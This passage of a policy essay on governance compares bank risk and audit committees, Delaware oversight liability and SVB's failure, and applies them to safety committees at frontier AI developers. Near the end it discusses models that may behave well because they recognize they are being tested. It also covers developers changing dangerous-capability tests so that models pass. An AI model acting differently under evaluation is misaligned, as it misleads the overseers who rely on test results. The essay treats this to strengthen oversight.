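Among banks large enough to be required to have a risk committee, Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared those that had to create one with those that already had one in 2010. Both groups faced Dodd-Frank's other new rules, such as stress tests, so a difference between them would suggest that the committee had an effect. The researchers left out the years between the law's passage and each bank's compliance. They also compared banks above the $10 billion threshold with smaller banks that had no risk committee.

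Their main measure was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. They also looked at losses on the worst days, bad loans, the use of derivatives and the estimated chance of default. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), the researchers' summary of the final version, covers 2005 to 2018 and 120 variations of the test. Risk was significantly lower with the committee or the chief risk officer in 3 percent of the variations and significantly higher in 14 percent. There was no detectable difference in the other 83 percent.

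The 2019 version found that banks became less risky after the law passed, whether or not they had to add a committee, so the drop in risk was probably due to other rules or to the economic recovery.

This doesn't prove that risk committees are useless, for three reasons. The banks that would benefit most from a committee may have created one before the law required it, so those forced to add one may mostly have been banks with little need for it. The researchers also could not judge objectively from public biographies whether members understood risk, so they tested whether a committee existed and met some formal requirements, not whether it was competent. And a good committee might let a bank take more of the risks it understands.

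Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, support the first two points. They also found no fall in risk at banks that the law forced to create a committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, particularly if the committee's members had more expertise in the subject. This result depends on how risk is measured. Banks with voluntary committees lost less on their worst days in the stock market, but their share prices moved more overall.

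The same researchers interviewed committee chairs and concluded that the committees did real monitoring. But at the banks in the study, tasks that regulators required took up about half of the meeting time, which left less for unanticipated risks. None of the chairs said they would move risk oversight back to the audit committee if the law allowed it. Chairs are likely to favor keeping their own committees, but they were in a good position to know how much work the audit committee would inherit.

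### Silicon Valley Bank

These studies mostly cover ordinary years, and a risk committee might be useful only in a crisis. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee when it failed on 10 March 2023. Its assets of about $209 billion were well above even the higher threshold.

The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. It disclosed in its accounts that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity had unrealized losses of about $15 billion, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity. An audit committee that looked only for misreporting could have done that job perfectly and missed the danger.

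The risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven in 2021, but for about eight months of 2022 the bank had no chief risk officer, the executive who was supposed to keep the directors informed. In April 2022, when the bank's own model showed too much exposure to rising interest rates, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in place. This lowered the measured risk, although the bank still held the same bonds. The Federal Reserve's review later concluded that the board had not received adequate information from managers and had not held them accountable.

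Silicon Valley Bank's collapse doesn't show that the mandate was worthless, since most large banks had risk committees and survived the same rise in interest rates. But it is a useful warning for anyone designing a safety committee, because an AI developer could do something very similar. If a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, managers can change the test or raise the limit, sometimes for good reasons. A committee that sees only the new result will think the problem has gone away. It should also see the result under the old test and the reason for the change.

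### Which committee should a frontier developer use?

Suppose an audit committee meets eight times a year for three hours and spends a quarter of that time on AI safety. The directors then have six hours a year for AI safety, and six fewer for the accounts and the auditor. If the company releases a major model every two months, they have one hour per model, including the time they need to learn enough to ask sensible questions.

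The company could instead make the audit committee larger, and Ashraf and colleagues' results suggest this would help. But the stock exchanges expect every member of an audit committee to be able to read financial statements. A specialist in machine learning would have to learn some accounting and sit through discussions of tax and revenue, and the accountants would have to learn some machine learning and sit through discussions of AI safety. A larger audit committee makes sense for a company that uses AI to answer customers' questions, but it is a poor use of scarce experts at a company whose main danger is the model itself.

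If the whole board handles safety, every director hears about it, but Cunningham and colleagues' interviewees warned that full board meetings are too crowded to examine a subject in depth. The board can still decide the largest questions after a committee has done the detailed work.

One difficulty with a separate committee is deciding where its job ends. When two committees share a risk, each may assume the other is following up, or both may ask managers for the same presentation. Suppose hackers break into a developer's network. The audit committee, which oversees cybersecurity, asks about customers' data. Neither committee asks whether the hackers copied the model weights, because the safety committee, which oversees the models, assumes the audit committee has already asked.

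Herbold recommends joint meetings, regular calls between the committee chairs and a written record of who is responsible for what. For a frontier developer, the record might begin like this.

| Matter | Committee in charge | What the other committee does |
|---|---|---|
| Model tests and the choice of outside evaluators | Safety | Audit checks for payments that could compromise an evaluator |
| Theft of model weights | Safety | Audit receives the same incident report |
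| Other cybersecurity, such as customer and payroll data | Audit | Safety hears about any breach that could reach the models |
| Complaints from employees | Safety for tests and releases, audit for accounts | Each sees a list of all open complaints |
| Statements to investors about safety | Audit | Safety confirms that the technical claims are true |

One director could also sit on both committees and notice issues that neither is handling. Having more directors serve on both would bring back the overload that separate committees are meant to relieve. Two three-member committees with one shared member need five independent directors, which is all a seven-member board has if two members are executives. A smaller company may have to recruit directors, and the White House accord's target of a first committee meeting by 31 January leaves little time for that.

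A statute should therefore require a separate safety committee only at companies that train frontier models, and let companies that merely use them keep AI with the audit committee. The banks' experience is also a reason to keep the list of compulsory tasks short. The more meeting time directors spend proving to a regulator that they followed procedure, the less they have to ask why a test changed.

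## What do directors risk personally if oversight fails?

If audit committees are a guide, a director who asks too few questions on a safety committee will probably never have to pay out of pocket. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and Alphabet, makes directors liable for weak oversight only if they acted in bad faith, and even then insurance usually pays.

### The duty to have a reporting system and to use it

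The rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after its employees broke laws against paying doctors for referrals. Shareholders argued that the directors should have stopped the payments to doctors. A Delaware judge approved a settlement of their lawsuit and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that news of such problems reaches them, but that only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable.

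Delaware's supreme court adopted this standard in 2006 in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors are liable, according to Open Casebook, if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set them up and then consciously failed to monitor them. According to Quimbee's case summary, the bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Its directors escaped liability because the bank had a reporting system, even though it had failed.

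A shareholder who brings this kind of case normally sues on the company's behalf. If Calder's directors had ignored the warehouse supervisor's letters and Calder had paid investors $20 million over its false accounts, a shareholder could sue to make the directors repay Calder. The shareholder would receive nothing directly.

### The ice cream maker

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what having no oversight system can look like. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers (Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*).

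A lower court dismissed the shareholder's suit. It reasoned that Blue Bell had safety controls and that the complaint was really about how well they worked, according to Food Safety News' *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (2019). The supreme court disagreed because the controls existed in the factories, not in the boardroom. JD Supra notes that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular process for managers to report on it and no schedule for discussing it. Nominal compliance with federal food rules did not make up for this. The court considered food safety "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation", as quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

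That decision only let the suit continue. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025) makes clear that a $60 million settlement in 2020 ended a related lawsuit, not this one. This suit went to trial in February 2026, the first trial of a claim of this kind.

Blue Bell's former chief executive, Paul Kruse, testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports (Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026)). But a vice president testified that when the company found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, Kruse stopped further testing and sold the products (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026)). If the outside directors never heard about that decision, it may hurt Kruse more than it hurts them. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026)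 described a win for the directors as highly probable. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

### A developer with no safety committee

Suppose an AI developer has no safety committee, and its board spends its meetings on sales and computing contracts. Criminals use one of its models to shut down a hospital network, and the developer pays $200 million to settle the resulting claims. A shareholder obtains the board's minutes and finds no regular discussion of model testing.

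The shareholder could make almost the same argument as in *Marchand*. Model safety is as central to this company as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell, and tests run by the staff don't show that the directors monitored anything. The suit would have a reasonable chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, and companies usually start to discuss a settlement once a suit survives that motion.

Suppose the same company had a safety committee that met for half an hour each quarter and saw a slide reporting that all tests were complete. After the same accident with the same model, the shareholder could no longer use the easier argument, that the board had no oversight system. *Caremark Liability for Regulatory Compliance Oversight*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that a claim depends on whether a reasonable system existed and the board monitored it, not on whether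 the system worked. The shareholder would probably have to show that directors knew about specific warnings and ignored them.

After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a Delaware judge let a suit against the company's directors proceed in 2021, partly because the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. Boeing had created a safety committee in 2019, but the committee did not prevent an accident in January 2024, when a panel blew out of one of the company's jets in flight. The directors won dismissal of the suit over that accident, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*, though the committee may have had nothing to do with the dismissal.

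A good committee can also create evidence against its own members. In 2019 a Delaware judge let a suit proceed against directors of Clovis Oncology, a drug company. The directors had received detailed reports on a trial of the company's most important drug, and the reports allegedly showed that managers were counting results the trial's rules excluded. A safety committee that asks to see failed test results will get similar documents. A lawyer worried about the members' liability might advise them to ask for summaries instead.

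Advising directors to avoid learning about failed tests would be bad for the public and risky for the directors, since a court may see deliberate ignorance as bad faith. Directors who read the failed test, question the staff and still make a mistaken decision are in a much safer legal position.

### Harm to outsiders

Directors owe their duty of oversight to the company. In the hospital example, suppose patients and hospitals lost $3 billion but the developer paid only $200 million. The shareholder's suit could recover roughly $200 million, which would go to the developer. If the developer had paid nothing, there might be no damages to recover. The patients would have to sue under other laws, which usually make it easier to hold the company liable than a director who took no part in the decision.

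Courts also treat breaking the law differently from taking a business risk. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages, because deciding how much risk to take is part of a board's job. A developer's directors could defend the release of a dangerous but legal model in the same way. They would have a weaker defense if they knew the company was breaking the safety framework it had published under California's SB 53, because directors may not choose to break the law even when it is profitable.

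Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. That duty protects directors who delay a profitable release for safety's sake. The people affected have very little power to enforce it, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a minimum stake sue over the balance. At a listed company that stake is 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Unless the charter provides otherwise, getting the balance wrong is not in itself bad faith for a director with no personal interest in the decision.

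### Why directors rarely pay

In 1985 Delaware's supreme court held the directors of Trans Union liable for selling their company without informing themselves properly. The legislature responded by letting corporate charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. Nearly every public company in Delaware has such a clause. It can't excuse bad faith or disloyalty, so an oversight suit has to allege bad faith.

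Companies also promise to indemnify directors, which means paying their legal costs and often the damages. A company can't pay the damages in a suit brought on its own behalf, since it would be paying itself. Directors' and officers' insurance covers much of this gap, though policies normally exclude deliberate fraud.

*Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) reports 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors paid with their own money, ten of them about failures of oversight. The researchers searched court records and news reports and interviewed lawyers and insurers. Some payments may have stayed secret, but the researchers think they missed few. For comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone.

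| Case | Who paid | Personal payments | Why insurance or the company did not pay it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCom, 2005 | 12 outside directors | $24.75 million | The company had gone bankrupt, and insurers disputed the policy |
| Enron, 2004–2005 | Ten outside directors | $13 million to investors, and $1.5 million over employees' retirement plans | The company had gone bankrupt, and investors insisted on personal payments |
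| Ramtek, a computer graphics company | Two audit committee members | $300,000, plus legal fees | The company had bought no insurance |
| DHB Industries, 2011 | Three audit committee members | More than $1.6 million | The SEC charged them with fraud |

WorldCom's directors reportedly gave up about a fifth of their combined net worth, not counting homes and retirement accounts. The Enron directors' payments to investors were less painful because they equaled only 10 percent of what the directors had received from selling Enron shares while the fraud inflated the price.

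Black and colleagues describe a "perfect storm" behind such payments, in which the company is insolvent, the likely damages exceed its insurance, and investors have a strong claim, usually over a false prospectus. Some of the defendants must also be culpable and rich enough to be worth pursuing. Prospectus claims are easier to win because directors are liable for important false statements unless they show they took reasonable care. A director of a newly listed AI developer may therefore face more personal risk from what the prospectus said about safety than from a decision to release a model.

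In 2022 a federal judge ruled that two insurers did not have to defend Blue Bell's directors (Casady, 2022, *Insurers Don't Have to Defend Blue Bell in Shareholder Suit*). Insurers have paid to settle similar claims at many other companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026). Blue Bell's case may therefore have become the first oversight trial partly because nobody else was paying for a settlement, and not because the evidence was unusually strong.

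### The SEC and DHB's audit committee

The SEC can act against directors even if no shareholder sues. Between 2003 and 2005, managers at DHB Industries, which made body armor for the US military, overstated inventory and profits. The SEC charged all three members of the audit committee, Jerome Krantz, Cary Chasin and Gary Nadelman, with facilitating the fraud. Its enforcement director said the agency would not "second-guess the good-faith efforts of directors", but that these three had repeatedly ignored warning signs (Accounting Today's *SEC Charges Body Armor Supplier with Accounting Fraud*).

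Jerome Krantz, Cary Chasin and Gary Nadelman settled without admitting or denying the charges. The SEC's *Jerome Krantz, Cary Chasin, and Gary Nadelman* (2011) reports judgments of about $967,000 against Nadelman, $496,000 against Krantz and $206,000 against Chasin. Most of this was money they had to give back, with interest, and the penalty was $100,000 each. The judgments also barred them for life from serving as directors or officers of public companies, which could be a worse punishment for a professional director.

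### Does an expert risk more?

When the SEC required companies to disclose whether their audit committee had a financial expert, many people worried that the expert would become the obvious person to sue. Securities law already holds "experts" such as accountants responsible for the parts of a prospectus they certify. The SEC feared that extra liability would discourage the people it wanted on audit committees, so its 2003 rule states that naming someone as the financial expert does not make them an expert in that sense. Nor does it increase their duties or liability, or reduce anyone else's.

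Under the rule, being designated an expert does not increase a director's liability, but what the director knows still can. In 2004 a Delaware judge held an outside director of Emerging Communications liable for approving an unfair buyout, partly because he was an investment adviser who had good reason to know that the price was too low. A machine-learning specialist on a safety committee could face a similar argument after approving a test that was obviously too easy, while the other members could more plausibly say they didn't know.

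### Delaware and Texas since 2025

Delaware amended its company law in March 2025, after several companies left or threatened to leave the state. The main changes protect deals with controlling shareholders and do not alter directors' oversight duty. But the amendments also generally limit shareholders who inspect a company's records to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, making it harder to get the emails that show what directors knew. In June 2026 a judge let one claim continue in a dispute over pay at Fidelity National Financial. *Delaware court splits Foley pay fight at Fidelity National Financial* (Bongat, 2026) describes the ruling as the first court test of the rewritten law.

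Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, went further in May 2025. To hold a listed company's director liable, a shareholder must now prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. It is unclear whether a board's failure to set up any reporting system would meet that test. A listed company can also require shareholders to own a minimum stake before they sue on its behalf, as Tesla does. The minimum can be as high as 3 percent of the company's shares, which would be $30 billion of shares at a company worth $1 trillion.

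### Would more personal liability help?

Personal liability deters directors more than it should, given that the threat almost never comes true. Black and colleagues found that directors greatly overestimate the risk, and that fear of liability has long been a leading reason for turning down board seats. This fear probably makes some directors more careful, but it also keeps some good candidates away. A safety committee would struggle to replace them, because few people can both judge a model evaluation and pass a strict independence test. A professor with a modest salary may well turn down a seat over even a small chance of having to pay $1 million.

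Raising liability for every bad outcome would make this worse, and the directors most likely to accept a seat might be those who understood the danger least. A smaller penalty would be better if it applied only to conduct that directors can easily avoid, such as ignoring a written warning or approving a safety report they know is false. A director who did either could lose several years' fees and the right to serve on another developer's board. The law would also have to stop insurers and the company from covering the lost fees, because otherwise the ban would be the director's only penalty.

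## Which features would carry over to decisions about frontier models?

Most of the audit committee's powers would be useful to a safety committee, but several depend on things AI lacks, such as agreed rules and auditors who are themselves inspected. An audit committee also checks a report about what the company has already done, and has no say in whether the company sells a new product. The template is therefore best suited to checking the claims a developer publishes about its models, and least suited to deciding whether to release one.

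| Feature | Why it works in accounting | Does that hold for AI? | What a law would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Many accountants and retired executives have no tie to a given company | Only partly, because a few companies employ or fund so many of the experts | Cover ties to rival developers, large investors and suppliers |
| Power over the auditor | Every listed company needs an audit opinion, and several inspected firms can give one | Only partly, because developers set most of the terms | Let the committee choose the evaluator and the scope, and bar managers from vetoing the findings |
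| Advisers and budget | Hired accountants can read the same books as the staff | Only partly, because testing a model also takes computing time and access to unreleased versions | Guarantee both, as well as money |
| Complaints channel | Employees often notice false entries first | Yes | Send complaints straight to the committee, and let contractors and outside evaluators use the channel |
| Expertise | Accountants have recognized qualifications | No | Require a member who has built or tested large models |
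| Disclosure | Investors can compare accounts written under the same rules | No | Publish what the committee asked for and what changed, as well as its members' names |
| Sanction | Delisting threatens every listed company | No, since some developers are unlisted | Fine a developer that has no committee, and bar its releases until it has one |

The complaints channel needs the least new law, because California's SB 53 already requires large developers to have an anonymous one. They must send monthly updates to the person who complained and share complaints with officers and directors at least once a quarter. But the channel covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a shortened test might not qualify. With quarterly reporting, a developer could also release the model in question before its officers and directors see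 the complaint.

### Experts with ties to the industry

Few people can both read a model evaluation critically and pass a strict independence test, but a looser test would let in directors who hope to work for a developer soon. Appointing only outsiders with no technical background would also be a poor solution, because outside directors seem to perform worse when information about a company is hard to get.

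The shortage is less severe if the committee doesn't need a machine-learning specialist for everything. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) divide the work into three levels in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Audits of the model test whether it has dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards hold up, and they need scarce specialists. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and the protection of model weights, rely mostly on ordinary computer security skills. Audits of governance examine who can approve a release or override an objection, and an experienced corporate auditor can do them.

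Some important failures happen at the second level. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. An auditor can check whether a filter is running without knowing how to train a model. One specialist on a committee of three or four may therefore be enough if the committee also has staff for routine checks.

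### No accounting rules and no PCAOB

When Calder's auditor asks for the customer's letter, accounting rules determine whether the $600,000 sale counts. No comparable rule specifies how hard an evaluator must try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise under the White House accord with assessments of very different rigor. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications would benefit her business, but the gap she describes is real.

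The missing rules would need regular updating once written. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that fixed standards can do harm because they go out of date so quickly. In early 2023, for example, programs such as AutoGPT began using several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, a risk that auditors who had tested the model only as a writer of text had not looked for. Manheim and colleagues therefore want a permanent board to keep the standards current, as standing bodies do for accounting. It would cover the whole development process as well as the finished model.

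The board would have to recruit from the same small pool as the committees. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes that developers instead write the rules through an industry body under government supervision, much as FINRA does for stockbrokers. Minor changes, such as a new benchmark, could take effect immediately, and the supervising agency could suspend them afterward. This would be faster and bring in people who know the models. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while this body might have a dozen, each with a seat on its board, so a few companies could weaken a rule they all disliked.

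Someone also has to inspect the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill will lapse on 3 January unless it passes. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court.

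A licensed verifier has a license to lose, but AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under these plans the developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers. Calder's auditor had the same conflict of interest. Sarbanes-Oxley addressed it by having independent directors choose the auditor, and an AI law could do the same for verifiers. This would probably help less than it did in accounting, because a verifier with six possible clients would depend on each one much more than an audit firm with hundreds of clients depends on Calder. Having the regulator assign the verifiers would be safer.

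AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a developer, and so would have good reason to prevent ordinary accidents. But Thomas notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. An insurer whose losses stop at $500 million has little reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

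### Releases every few months

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models came out about every 110 days. At that rate, a developer audited yearly would release three models between audits. Findings about a model also go out of date fastest because people discover new ways around its safeguards, whereas governance changes slowly. It would make sense to audit governance once a year and test the model before every major release.

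An internal audit team could do much of this because it is always there. Schuett describes an arrangement in which the staff who build products manage the risks, a second group advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. However, these studies concern ordinary companies, and better-run companies may simply invest more in auditors.

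Outside auditors are easier to trust, but each one who sees a developer's secrets could leak them. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a chief auditor inside the company could bring in outside specialists and give each only the access they need. The most sensitive material could stay in a secure room. This seems the best compromise, provided the safety committee hires the chief auditor and managers can't dismiss them. An AI law would have to grant the committee this power explicitly.

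### Models that recognize tests

Calder's staff can tidy the warehouse before an announced stock count, but the pumps themselves don't change when someone counts them. A model, however, might behave well because it recognizes that someone is testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

Auditors arrive unannounced so that companies can't tidy the warehouse first. The nearest equivalent for AI is to compare test results with what models do in ordinary work, and Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models partly to make this comparison. But ordinary work may rarely give a model the chance to do something dangerous, so months of good behavior are weaker evidence than a successful stock count. Directors should ask how the evaluators checked whether the model recognized the test,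 and not treat a pass as equivalent to a clean audit opinion.

### Checking a report or stopping a release

Thomas argues that regulators have to act before a company releases a dangerous model, because the harm may be permanent and the company may be unable to pay for it. Directors elected by shareholders also owe very little to the outsiders who would suffer most of that harm.

The audit committee template offers only a partial answer. The SEC's disclosure rules require the committee to state whether it recommended that the board include the audited accounts in the annual report. A safety law could similarly forbid a model's release until the committee had received the complete test results and the evaluator's report and published its recommendation. Directors would still be checking a report, but before the release instead of after it. Managers could go ahead against the committee's advice,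 but they would have to do so publicly.

Publicity may not be enough if rivals are about to release a similar model. A negative recommendation could go automatically to a regulator with the power to stop the release. This would protect outsiders better than a veto for the directors, because an agency that answers to the public would make the final decision. Developers can also add a veto voluntarily. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads Anthropic's policy as creating veto points for two executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust on big advances in capability.

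### What a committee could have done in August

A dispute over one sentence in Anthropic's August report is closer to an audit committee's usual work. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes its models improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model and fix what the tests find.

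In the public version of the report, published on 14 August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than double ("not yet by a factor of 2"). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in a private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

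In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

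If a safety committee with an audit committee's powers had received the draft in early August, the directors could have compared the two versions and asked why the public one left out a possibility that the company took seriously in private. They could also have asked for a forecast for the autumn, because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress. If they kept a list of open objections, it would have included one from METR, whose *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had criticized Anthropic's February report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since February, and the directors should have asked for the result under the old one too, for the same reason that Silicon Valley Bank's directors needed to see the old measure of risk.

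The committee could have seen at least as much as METR did, and met METR without managers in the room. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal metrics on training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, although it could refuse individual requests. This evidence would not have settled whether the rate of progress had doubled. Even in October, METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was about 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Directors with no technical expertise could easily have accepted the answer "not yet by a factor of 2".

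With an audit committee's power to settle disputes about reporting, the directors could have made Anthropic write "close to two, and possibly above it". They could also have held back that part of the report until METR finished, which would have taken 12 weeks. If an executive had been required to certify the report personally, as *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* proposes, they might have corrected the sentence before signing.

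The directors could also have handled disputes about secrecy. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, but the redactions let the company decide what readers could learn about its own accuracy. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto publication of a more limited review in October, although it made no redactions. A committee could decide which redactions were necessary and send the full text to a government agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena the full text.

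None of these powers would have let the committee slow the research or take a model away from Anthropic's own staff. But the public would have had a more accurate report up to three months earlier, and the directors would have known that the company was close to its own warning line. Anthropic's trustees could have done part of this without a new law. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trustees could request an outside review of the August report but had not.

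### Too few companies for statistics

Nobody could evaluate a mandate for about six developers the way researchers evaluated the 2002 Act. If each developer had a 20 percent chance of a serious incident each year and committees cut this to 10 percent, six developers with committees would have about two incidents over three years. But if the committees had no effect, there would still be a 27 percent chance of two or fewer. A standard comparison would need about 200 developer-years of data with committees and 200 without, and six developers would take 33 years to supply the first 200.

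A law that covered every frontier developer at once would also leave no comparison group. Congress could pick three of the six developers at random to start early. But even if all three then did better than all of the others, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. Leaving the other three without a committee for long would also be hard to justify, and a good committee might make its company look worse by exposing more incidents.

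A regulator could learn more by testing the committees. An inspector could put a deliberately weakened test in the directors' papers, see whether anyone asked about it, and disclose the flaw before the directors made a decision. Ten trials at each developer would be enough to distinguish a committee that catches most of the flaws from one that catches hardly any. The trials would measure whether directors notice problems, but not whether the models become safer.
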